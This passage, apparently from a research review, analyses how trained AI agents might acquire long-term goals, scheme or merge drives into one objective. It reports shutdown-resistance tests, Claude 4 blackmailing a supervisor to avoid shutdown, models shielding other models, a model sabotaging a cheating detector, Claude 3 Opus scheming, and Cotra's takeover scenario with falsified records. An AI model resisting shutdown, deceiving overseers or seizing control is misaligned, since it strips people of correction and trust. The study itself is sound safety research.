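Their example world has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The right policy is always to move on.

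If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average, and always moving on earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward function wrongly gives +1 for the instrumental state instead of the true −1, moving on appears to earn 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state forever appears to earn 1 per step. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will therefore stay there, and its true average will be −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

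Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how slight the confusion is. For any fixed minimum value of β, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the policy that maximizes the mistaken reward earns an average true reward of −1. This happens because the agent can't return often to the state that matters, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is merely on the way.

They also show how a common way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm treats their judgments as being only about what happens in each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. If every clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so the confusion is complete. Something similar happened in an earlier study that trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an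 agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never went for the key.

This work concerns the reward that designers give, whereas Ngo's suggestion concerns the goal that a policy learns. An agent stuck on a ladder might be pursuing its reward perfectly. The two problems could still compound each other. Designers often reward partial progress to speed up learning, and if they do so across many tasks, they reinforce the means directly as well as through the rewards that follow. Marklund and colleagues suggest that if an agent's real job is to shut down, and its reward gives some credit for each step towards shutting down, the agent may earn the most reward by staying on and taking those steps indefinitely.

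### Tests with a shutdown script

Being able to keep running is a useful means for a language model, and researchers have tested whether models protect it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began publishing such tests in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

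Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions to comply with shutdown. A plain instruction reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but only 2 per cent of the time when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

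Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined an earlier version of the test and offered a simpler explanation. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to finish what it treated as its main task, and often treated the shutdown notice as a possible part of a puzzle. When the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The team also removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after finishing the task, and they complied every time.

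That last result is the most direct evidence on whether staying switched on had become an end in itself. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. These models resisted only while shutdown would have kept them from finishing the task, as they would if staying on were only a means to finishing it. The Palisade researchers agree that something like a drive to finish the task explains much of what they saw, and say they never claimed to have found a wish to survive. Grok 4 was not one of the DeepMind team's three models, so its resistance under milder instructions still needs an explanation, though a stronger drive to finish would be enough.

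An experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain by the task alone. Claude 4, given access to a fictional company's email, learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one variant, Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement shared their goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company or distrusted what they had read about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, and the test can't show whether reinforcement instilled a value or the model picked it up from human writing.

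Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help with the task, and it isn't self-preservation. One explanation is that the models were imitating patterns in human data, since people protect those they love and sometimes strangers.

How much the distinction between means and ends matters for safety depends on how a policy gets its goals. If each copy of a model takes its goal from its instructions, it could conclude separately in each long task that more access and fewer interruptions would help. Across thousands of tasks, this would look much like a lasting desire for power. But people could still restrain the model by writing a limit into the instructions and ranking it above the task, as the shutdown tests did with some success. A policy that valued access for itself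 would have a reason to get around the limit whatever its instructions were, and rewording them would rule out only the methods that people had thought to name.

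## Whether goals learned within episodes reach beyond them

Money and access stay useful to an agent after a task ends only if the agent has beyond-episode goals, meaning goals about what happens after the current episode. The most alarming predictions of 2022 therefore depend on such goals, which training does not directly reward.

### Nine points or ten

Training adds up reward only to the end of the episode, so an agent that copies a password gets no reward for a fortune the password earns it a month later. Copying the password affects the agent's reward only if it takes time away from the task, which lowers the reward.

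Now suppose an episode has ten steps, and the agent earns one point for each step it spends on the task. Three equally skilled agents might do the following:

| Agent | Conduct in the episode | Score | Conduct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the episode | Works on the task for all ten steps | 10 | Works on whatever task it has |
| Has a later aim and acts on it at once | Works for nine steps and spends one on the later aim | 9 | Goes on diverting effort to the later aim |
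| Has a later aim and waits | Works for all ten steps, because a good record serves the later aim | 10 | Pursues the later aim when it safely can |

Suppose an agent scores 9 instead of 10 because it pursues a goal beyond the episode. Training selects against it, but the agent can reach 10 either by losing that goal or by learning to put it off, and we can't tell from the score which has happened.

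The pressure also weakens as lapses become rarer. If the agent diverts a step with probability *p*, its average score is 10 − *p*. For a yes-or-no choice like the trash robot's, the average push against diverting is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the agent diverts a step in half its episodes but only about 0.01 when it does so in one in a hundred, so an agent could keep a small habit of this kind for a long time.

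The agent that waits is at a disadvantage too. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, argues that a schemer, such as this agent, has to work out that a good score serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If this took up a tenth of one step per episode, the schemer would score 9.9, and training would select against it as well, though more weakly. Carlsmith suggests deliberately increasing the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure and making them reason in notes that people can read.

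In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer could avoid much of this disadvantage by relying on quick habits for ordinary work while still behaving like a schemer in new situations.

### Where an episode really ends

Carlsmith warns that the word "episode" has two meanings. Engineers usually apply it to a natural unit such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. He defines it as the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't be longer than six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after that. It may be far shorter, but engineers can't shorten it just by calling a smaller unit an episode.

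*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the time span of an agent's learned goals can differ from the one its training was meant to produce. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 points per round, compared with −1/2 for always defecting. The researchers set the training method to count only the current round's reward, so an agent trained as they intended should defect every time.

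Agents trained by REINFORCE alone almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, agents in large populations often cooperated. An agent that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the method compares the agents, and the method copies it.

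Even changing the learning rule could have this effect. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, so it tends to repeat itself. Its estimate for defecting therefore comes mostly from rounds that followed a defection, where the reward is −1/2, and its estimate for cooperating mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

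Krueger and colleagues found a remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another agent collected the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most cases, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where the learners could raise their accuracy by changing which users stayed and what those users liked.

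These results describe the pressure that training applies rather than the goals an agent has. In the REINFORCE version, the whole policy was a single number that set the chance of defecting, so it could not represent or value a future round. But the experiment shows that an agent can come to give up present reward for later reward under a method that its designers believed to be short-sighted. Developers who compare several trained models and keep the best also add a layer of selection, although Carlsmith thinks such layers may be much weaker than the direct updates.

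Designers may also want a model to pursue outcomes beyond the period they measure. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that immediately rewards a model for decisions that look good for long-term profit. If the company's judges are skilled enough, the policy that earns the most reward might be one that actually aims at long-term profit. But the model could instead learn to seek the judges' approval, which would earn the same reward wherever the judges are right.

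### Why a goal might carry no deadline

Ngo expected capable policies to extend their goals for the same reason they extend their skills, which is that they reason with abstract concepts not tied to one domain. "Understand the world" and "have more novel experiences" don't refer to any particular time or place. A bounded version would be something like "have more novel experiences, but not too many, and stop after a certain time". Ngo saw little reason for a policy to stay within such bounds as it became more intelligent. People evolved to pursue goals in small groups and territories, and now pursue them across the globe. When they think about such goals in the abstract, he wrote, "there's often no natural stopping point".

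Ngo acknowledged in a footnote that this argument assumes networks learn relatively simple strategies. An astronomically large table could list the right action for every situation that arises in tasks shorter than a year, and it would perform perfectly on them without containing any goal that could extend to a longer task. Ngo thought that realistic networks would have to use simpler strategies, such as reasoning about outcomes. The argument then depends on whether a network can represent an outcome more simply without a time limit than with one, and he offered no measurement of that.

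Another footnote describes how training could favour distant goals by removing near ones. An agent that wants as many resources as possible today will misbehave visibly, and people will penalise it. An agent with a long-term goal and situational awareness has reasons to behave well, since people are more likely to deploy a model they trust, and a high score may protect its goal from further change. Ngo called this deceptive alignment. In the ten-step example, the undesirable goals that survive training are those an agent waits to pursue.

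Carlsmith takes seriously the case for goals without a time limit. A model trained on mathematics problems might naturally learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given". Even if it has only five minutes for each problem, it might still care about the answer after the time runs out. But Carlsmith also points out that if the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because this made an eventual solution more likely, it would get no marks, and training would make such letters rarer.

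A model could also learn a time limit as part of its goal. Carlsmith suggests that an assistant might learn to finish each job within 100 clicks or keystrokes. He is unsure how this budget would apply outside training, where a user might take three days to reply. He thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within an episode only if its limit matches a stretch of calendar time. A budget also limits how much a model does more than how far ahead its goals reach, since the model could use its last click to start a program that runs for years.

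Some goals need no time limit because they don't concern later outcomes. A model might care about giving an honest answer but not about the answer's consequences. Carlsmith counts this as a goal within the episode, even though the model has no concept of episodes.

Varied training affects deadlines as it does other shared features. If some tasks last two minutes and others two weeks, training won't strengthen any fixed deadline across all of them. It will strengthen the habit of finishing within whatever time the task allows, because that helps on every task. But it may do nothing to make the policy indifferent to what happens afterwards. Most episodes simply end, and in those, caring about the aftermath doesn't lower the policy's reward. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun had no reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand wall until the coin moved.

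Reward has never followed an event after the end of an episode, so one could also object, in the spirit of shard theory, that training can't have strengthened a desire for such events. But "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" and "get gold coins" have the same record of reward if the agent has never had to choose between them, so the objection doesn't settle which goal the agent learned. The objection is stronger against long-term planning than against long-term preferences. Training has never rewarded plans that take years, so an agent might value coins in the distant future and still rarely act to get them.

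Carlsmith doubts that the human comparison tells us much about what to expect. Some people try to influence the very distant future even though evolution never selected for effects a trillion years away, so long-term goals can arise without direct selection. But many people do difficult intellectual work without ever examining their goals systematically, and those who do examine them often choose short-term ones. He worries that researchers who care about the far future too readily assume that any rational mind would come to care about it too.

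### From a high score to lasting control

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* explains how an agent trained for reward could end up seeking permanent power. In her story, a company called Magma releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of its AI model, Alex, to do research, and they work so fast that people lose track of the details. Staff still send rewards, but they have to base them on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that an Alex that still maximises reward would then do best by taking control of its rewards. People can't give it the maximum all the time, because training works only if better results get more reward, and because people make mistakes. Once the copies are powerful enough, a takeover offers a higher expected reward than continued good service.

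Cotra thinks a takeover would serve Alex whichever version of the score it cared about. Alex could seize the data centre and defend it, force the staff to enter high scores, or show them false records of what its copies were doing. She describes this as Alex generalising well, since it would be applying the skill it learned in training to a new setting. Training a larger model on broader data often fixes ordinary faults, but it would probably not fix this one.

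This part of her argument depends on how far ahead Alex's goals reach. If Alex cares only about the reward for its current episode, it would have a reason to take over only if it could succeed and benefit before the episode ended. Ngo saw the same difficulty, noting that "get high reward" seems to be an exception to his claim about unlimited goals because reward is defined only within an episode. He answered that advanced systems may train on very long episodes, and that a policy able to interfere with its training could lengthen them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers an even narrower goal, in which a model wants high reinforcement for each individual action and so would have even less interest in lasting control.

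For the case in which Alex has a mixture of motives, Cotra compares Magma to people trying to control a technologically advanced alien species with rewards and punishments meant to change what the aliens want. Some people have told her that models willing to cause great harm should be rare, as psychopaths are among humans. She replies that humans under the near-absolute control of a group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopathic to rebel. She thinks any moral rules Alex kept might lead it to limit the damage during a takeover, but that it would need an extreme form of obedience to leave people in charge.

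Cotra's comparison assumes that the copies would want things that human control denies them. A mixture of short-term motives, such as finishing tasks and pleasing users, might give them little to rebel about. Cotra would have to reply that at least one drive strengthened early in training, such as a drive to understand the world, grows into something more ambitious. She says that natural biases in the network or the training method would probably determine which drives do so, and that these biases are unlikely to favour us. She doesn't show that any drive must grow in this way.

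### Before or because of situational awareness

Carlsmith asks whether a goal that reaches beyond the episode would form before a model understands its training, after it does, or because the goal would improve its score. Suppose an agent trained to collect gold coins comes to value coins over all time. While it doesn't know that other episodes exist, this goal produces the same behaviour as valuing coins within the episode, and training reinforces both equally. Later the agent learns how training works. It concludes that it will get the most coins if it survives training unchanged, so it starts trying to score well for that reason.

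A goal that reaches beyond the episode could also form later in training. Carlsmith imagines a scientist AI that already understands its training but has no plan to exploit it. Its goals keep changing, and it eventually wants to understand as much about the universe as it can. It realises only then that good scores would help it do that.

In both cases the long-term goal arises for some other reason, and the scheming follows. Training might instead produce the goal because the goal leads to scheming. Suppose a model's curiosity lasts only for the episode and distracts it from its work. Training could remove the distraction by making the model care about the work. It could also extend the curiosity beyond the episode, since a model with a long-term interest in knowledge has a reason to score well now. If this happens, it matters little how rare such goals are, because training would be moving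 the model towards any goal that led it to score well. Not all of these goals would be dangerous. Carlsmith mentions a model that scores well because it wants its developers to get pay rises.

Carlsmith is unsure that training could follow this path. Gradient descent, the training procedure, makes tiny changes that each improve the score. Extending the time horizon of a model's curiosity by a few minutes would probably not lead it to scheme, so the change would bring no extra reward. He gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith still doesn't rule the path out, because people have underestimated small improvements before, as when they claimed that eyes could not have evolved. He also describes an easier path, in which one of a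 model's many drives already leads to a little scheming, and training strengthens that drive because it raises the score.

The timing determines how much engineers can do about it. Before the coin-collector understands its situation, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalise it for choosing the later coins. Like moving the coin in some CoinRun levels, this remedy depends on including enough such cases. Once the agent understands its situation, it may recognise the test and take the coins now while still wanting the later ones. Language models read about AI training before any reinforcement begins, so engineers may have little or no time in which the remedy works reliably.

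Even a successful schemer's goals might change. Once any long-term goal leads to the same high score, which goal the model has no longer affects its behaviour in training, and Carlsmith thinks the model could drift from one such goal to another. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that only ever earns reward in training might eventually become a reward-seeker, because its other motives go unused and weaken. In the ten-step example, the agent that waits could come to care only about the episode, without any change in its score.

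Carlsmith's personal estimate of the overall probability of scheming was about 25 per cent. It applied to a model somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained on varied, long tasks by the standard methods of the time. He thought that shorter tasks, or more thorough testing before a model understands its situation, might be fairly simple ways to reduce the risk.

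### Caring about other episodes' rewards

The evidence in 2025 and 2026 that models pursue scores raises the narrower question of whether a reward-seeker would care only about its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a model that wants reward for its current episode with one that wants reward for every copy that shares its weights. It describes the second as essentially a schemer, because it would have reason to cooperate with other copies and to hide behaviour that might lead developers to withdraw the model.

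Training can distinguish goals confined to one episode from broader goals only if episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and then, in a separate episode that developers score on its own, has to report honestly what it did. A model that cares about all its copies might hide the cheating to keep developers from removing the flaw, and it would lose points on the report. Similarly, when several copies work on parts of one program and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that helps the others finishes less of its own work. According to the essay, current training rarely seems to create such conflicts, but probably will more often as copies increasingly train together.

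A model that loses points in this way might come to care only about its own episode, or it might learn to hide its wider interest until later. The essay favours the narrower outcome because the two motives aim at the same thing and differ only in scope, so a small change to the weights could turn one into the other. But a reward-seeker already studies how people supervise it, which is much of what it would need to hide its wider interest. Developers' checks before release might also favour models that hide, since a model that cares only about its current episode has no reason to care whether it is released. The essay gives a 55 per cent chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about its current episode, 25 per cent that it would have a wider interest and protect it by hiding it, and 20 per cent that it would have a wider interest and not protect it. These estimates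 are based on the arguments, not on a test.

The essay cites one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. Researchers built a model that cheats on its tasks and asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to make the classifier subtly worse, although nobody would use the classifier to judge that episode. Because the researchers deliberately produced the cheating, this doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to such behaviour.

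The agents that attacked Hugging Face are another ambiguous case. Those that risked their own scores to help other copies may have cared about reward in other episodes, but a trained habit of collaboration could explain their behavior just as well.

Developers could investigate the scope of a model's motives more directly by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A model that wants reward for its current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, while a model that wants lasting influence should refuse, to avoid being found out. But the test can't identify every schemer, because a model that simply wants to do its job properly would also refuse.

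At least one widely used model has behaved somewhat like the agent that waits. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model schemes when it treats its influence after training as a means to something else. According to that essay, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes in general, but it does in certain situations to protect its values. It schemes for the sake of animal welfare in some situations concerning animals, and to avoid long-run harm in certain others.

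Compared with an imagined coin-collector, this is stronger evidence that a model can have aims beyond the episode, and that these can affect its behavior during training. It doesn't show that reinforcement on many tasks produced those aims, since a model can also acquire values from the text it reads or from training meant to give it a particular character. It also differs from the picture of one unlimited goal that comes to dominate all others. Mallen and Shlegeris think many people too quickly infer from scheming that a model has the same long-term goal in every context. The results are consistent with a model that always cares about animals and avoiding harm, but they also illustrate how a model could scheme for different values in different contexts.

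## Whether separate habits merge into one objective

A model that schemes for animals in some situations and to prevent long-run harm in others might be acting on one set of values or on two separate drives. Daniel Filan's 2023 interview with Quintin Pope on the AI safety podcast AXRP covered whether superhuman AI would look like ruthless optimisation or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Even if reinforcement first produces such a mishmash, it may not last, because further training could remove conflicts between the desires, or the model could notice and resolve them itself.

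Someone who values both time and money has a single objective, in the sense that matters here, if they trade one for the other at the same rate in every situation. An assistant with separate habits may not do this. Suppose it has learned to spend ten minutes to save a dollar of computing cost in programming jobs, and to pay a dollar to save five minutes in email jobs. Each habit earned reward in the jobs where it formed. But on a day with one job of each kind, the assistant ends up with the same money and five minutes less than if it had made neither trade.

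### Why the pieces might merge

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes step by step how an agent might get rid of such waste. The agent starts with many shallow heuristics. Because its world is too complicated for them, it also acquires a general-purpose search, a procedure that finds actions leading to a desired state of the world. Ruthenis thinks training won't point this search straight at reward, because the heuristics contain knowledge about what works that the agent has not recorded anywhere else, so bypassing them would lower its score.

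The heuristics steer the agent's search, and the agent also uses search to infer what each heuristic seems to be for, by tracking when it fires and simulating how it would respond in other situations. In this way, a set of reflexes for choosing chess moves becomes the aim of winning at chess.

Ruthenis calls the next step value compilation. If two aims together keep some third thing steady, the agent concludes that the third thing was its real aim. He imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and decides on reflection that he values signs of high status. The man would now trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Merging can thus turn the old aims into means that the agent will drop when something else works better.

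Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect separate habits to merge into one objective. An agent whose drives take turns controlling it works against its own past and future choices. Consulting a long list of rules is slow. A few abstract aims also give guidance in unfamiliar places that lack the usual cues. No single heuristic tracks reward well but the whole set does, so training might directly build in a drive to combine them.

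He doesn't claim that the result must be a single aim. A taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma may never affect each other, in which case both remain. The order of events also matters. Someone who reads about spiders for years in a country with few of them may come to value spiders, then decide after moving abroad to like them from a distance. If the same person had met live spiders from the start, they might have ended up roughly neutral.

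Ngo returned to the question in *Value systematization* (2023), which he defines as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral feelings and comes to care mainly about total welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might then lie whenever lying would increase total welfare. In an AI, he suggests, curiosity, a liking for more tools and a habit of stockpiling could become the goal of "gaining power over the world". Obedience and human morality could instead become the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting.

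Ngo suggests two ways separate habits could merge into one objective. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so a model may come to represent one broad value in place of several narrow ones. Or the model may reason about how to balance its aims in a new situation, and training may then store the conclusion in its weights. The merging may also happen after release, when the model meets something new. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

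On this account, a wish for high reward is an unstable end point for merging habits. It is a simple goal during training but has no clear meaning once nobody is scoring, so Ngo expects further systematization to push a model towards goals about outcomes in the world. Christiano suggested that the model could instead care about the reward it would get if its episode were part of the training data. Ngo thinks "part of the training data" has too many borderline cases for that goal to become definite.

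### Soares on the diamond maximizer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that the merging of separate habits into one objective would defeat the hopeful version of shard theory. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he discussed Turner's story of an AI that develops a lasting concern for diamonds.

His argument depends on varied training. If the training covers only diamonds, he wrote, the result is an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it think, its designers have to add tasks that demand thinking, and the rewards on those tasks strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The interest in diamonds would probably also split into several interests that only approximate it, such as an interest in glittering things, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being close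 to diamonds.

Soares expected the trouble to start when such an AI became clever enough to reflect. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or care less about the people in front of them, and their original feelings don't determine which. The stronger feeling doesn't necessarily last, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

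Turner replied that an agent uses its present values to choose its future ones. An agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to will reject a set of values that would produce none. He accepted that this could go wrong, but he expected an agent to end up making a lot of diamonds if its diamond shard was strong when the agent reconciled its drives.

The reply is convincing if the agent is thinking about diamonds when it reconsiders its values. But a shard is active only in some contexts, and the agent might reflect in the middle of a mathematics problem, when its diamond shard is inactive and its drive for neat explanations is strong. Soares and Turner were also partly answering different questions. Soares's institute posed the diamond maximizer problem to test whether anyone knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. Solving it means building an AI that definitely optimises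 one simple quantity, which Turner had not claimed to do.

### Why the pieces might stay separate

Training removes a conflict between drives only if the conflict lowers reward. If the assistant's inconsistent trade-offs come up together in one episode out of 200 and lower the reward there by 2 per cent, the average loss is 0.01 per cent. An inconsistency that small could last through a great deal of training. If every episode mixes programming with email, the average loss is the full 2 per cent, and the pressure to remove the inconsistency is 200 times as strong. Long, mixed episodes may therefore matter more than a curriculum that covers many subjects, because short tasks of one kind each would seldom engage two drives at once.

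Even a harmful conflict between values can be resolved more easily by adding an exception than by forming a new, broader value. One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that a person whose two moral rules collide can make an exception for that case and keep both rules. Chess experts seem to develop this way, with their rules becoming finer and gaining more exceptions. A large network can store many exceptions. Ngo himself expects early general AI systems to preserve their existing values more than people do, because networks are less limited in space and data than brains and have less need to simplify. He also notes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their taste in food.

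Ngo also describes an opposite process, which he calls value concretization. An AI that values resources in general might be trained further on tasks where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would then get the same reward, and if that is the simpler goal, it could replace the broader one. Long training on a narrow range of tasks could therefore undo some of the merging that varied training produced.

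A harder objection came from another commenter under the same essay, apparently Ruthenis, who said he had once held "a model basically identical to this one" but had dropped it. He asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to value some W that happens to generate them. The agent might use W as a quick guide, as someone who loves Alice and Bob might work for a healthy economy for their sake, but it would keep checking W against X, Y and Z. People do forget which was the end and which was the means, but he attributed this to a drift in human values that an ideal agent would avoid.

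Ngo answered that the old values are often too vague to serve as a check. Biologists before Darwin had a muddled idea of how organisms fit their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed the idea itself. Similarly, a person with several moral rules has no definite answer to what counts as lying in an unusual case until a wider principle settles it. If Ngo is right, merging is most likely for vague drives that apply together in new situations, and least likely for drives with clearly defined objects, such as a diamond or a passed test.

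Some drives may also resist merging directly. Ruthenis's model allows for heuristics that interfere with the agent's own thinking, for example by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends, or by stopping the merging partway and leaving the agent less consistent. Such a drive keeps its influence on the final objective while others lose theirs. By the same logic, a developer who wanted a model to stay honest would do better to train a reluctance to reason its way out of honesty than to train honest answers alone.

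### What the coherence theorems prove

The older argument that capable agents end up with one objective comes from decision theory. Suppose an assistant prefers tool A to tool B because A is faster, B to C because B is cheaper, and C to A because C is more private, and it will pay a cent to swap its tool for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C, then B, then A again, leaving the assistant with its original tool and three cents less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat it until the assistant runs out of money.

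Many writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" to conclude that an agent must either act as though it maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of a number attached to each outcome) or be open to avoidable losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this.

An agent with a gap in its preferences shows how the inference can fail. Suppose it cares about privacy and speed but has no rate of exchange between them. It has no preference between a private tool A and a fast tool B, or between B and A-minus, which is A with a small fee, but it prefers A to A-minus. No utility function fits these preferences, because giving A and B equal values, and B and A-minus equal values, would make A and A-minus equal too. A trader could try to move the agent from A to B and then from B to A-minus, leaving it with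 a needless fee. The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, and it can follow that rule without having a single scale of value.

The rule requires some memory, and in a long chain of choices it makes the agent's next step depend on what it turned down before. Some defenders of the coherence arguments also replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since real theorems do link avoiding particular kinds of loss to particular kinds of consistency. Others found it hard to imagine a highly capable and useful system with gaps like these, and asked for a concrete example. A set of shards that bargain afresh in each context seems to be a candidate, although nobody has shown that such a system could be highly capable.

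The claim that an agent "acts as though it maximises utility" can also be trivial. Any agent, even a robot that only twitches, counts as a perfect maximiser if its utility is set to 1 for whatever it did and 0 for everything else. A useful theorem therefore has to limit what the utility may depend on. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a fully predictable world and values that concern only its state at one final time. Behaviour can then fail the test. If an agent heads for outcome X when Y was equally open to it, and on another occasion heads for Y when X was equally open, no strict preference between them explains both choices. An agent that cares about how it reaches an outcome, or about keeping a promise on the way, also fails, though it may be sensible.

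Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the connection against Rohin Shah and other doubters. Her title refers to a force, which is weaker than a proof that agents end up as maximisers. This force is only as strong as the losses that inconsistency causes, and it acts only if training or the agent's own reasoning responds to those losses. In the three-tool example, the force does not act on an agent that never meets a trader.

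Shards could also merge completely without creating the danger Ngo describes, which further requires the merged value to be broader than the aims that went into it. If a set of shards settled on one utility function, it might just be a compromise among their values, with a little weight on diamonds, some on honesty and some on tidy folders. Some defenders of shard theory expect many such agents to end up this way and consider this a mild claim.

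### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, usually ten times per prompt and with the options in both orders.

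They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model's chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a spread of 1, the formula predicts that the model picks the better one 76 per cent of the time.

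Larger models gave answers that fitted a utility function better. They were more decisive and produced fewer preference cycles of the kind that a money pump exploits. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the larger models' internal activity, so the utilities correspond to something that the networks represent.

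Other tests came closer to measuring goals. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. In 20 short scenarios where one situation made a good outcome more likely, they tended to value that situation in proportion to how likely it made the outcome, as if it were a means to an end. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, such as by having hard work lower the odds of a promotion. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but the utilities failed to predict a sizeable minority of answers.

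Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini change with the wording of the questions, as critics of such surveys worry. They used seven languages, altered punctuation and spelling, rephrased the questions, and relabeled the options. Each model's rankings stayed highly correlated across these versions. The rankings also stayed stable when the question came after long stretches of unrelated software work, which is some evidence against the view that a change of context changes the values.

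When a model had no firm preference between two outcomes, it often gave the same letter whichever order they were listed in. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The researchers treated this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions of held-out choices. But the same kind of averaging across settings would hide a drive that depends on context, because a model that always chose one outcome in one setting and the other in a second would be recorded as indifferent.

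A unified goal requires consistent preferences, but consistency is fairly weak evidence of one. A utility function over 500 outcomes can represent hundreds of unrelated likes and dislikes, as long as they form a ranking. The models were also stating preferences about imagined worlds, with nothing to gain or lose. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave up something it was trying to achieve in one job for a gain in another, at the rate its answers implied. The utilities of different developers' models also grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, reinforcement on many tasks may have contributed little to the consistency.

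### Errors that vary from run to run

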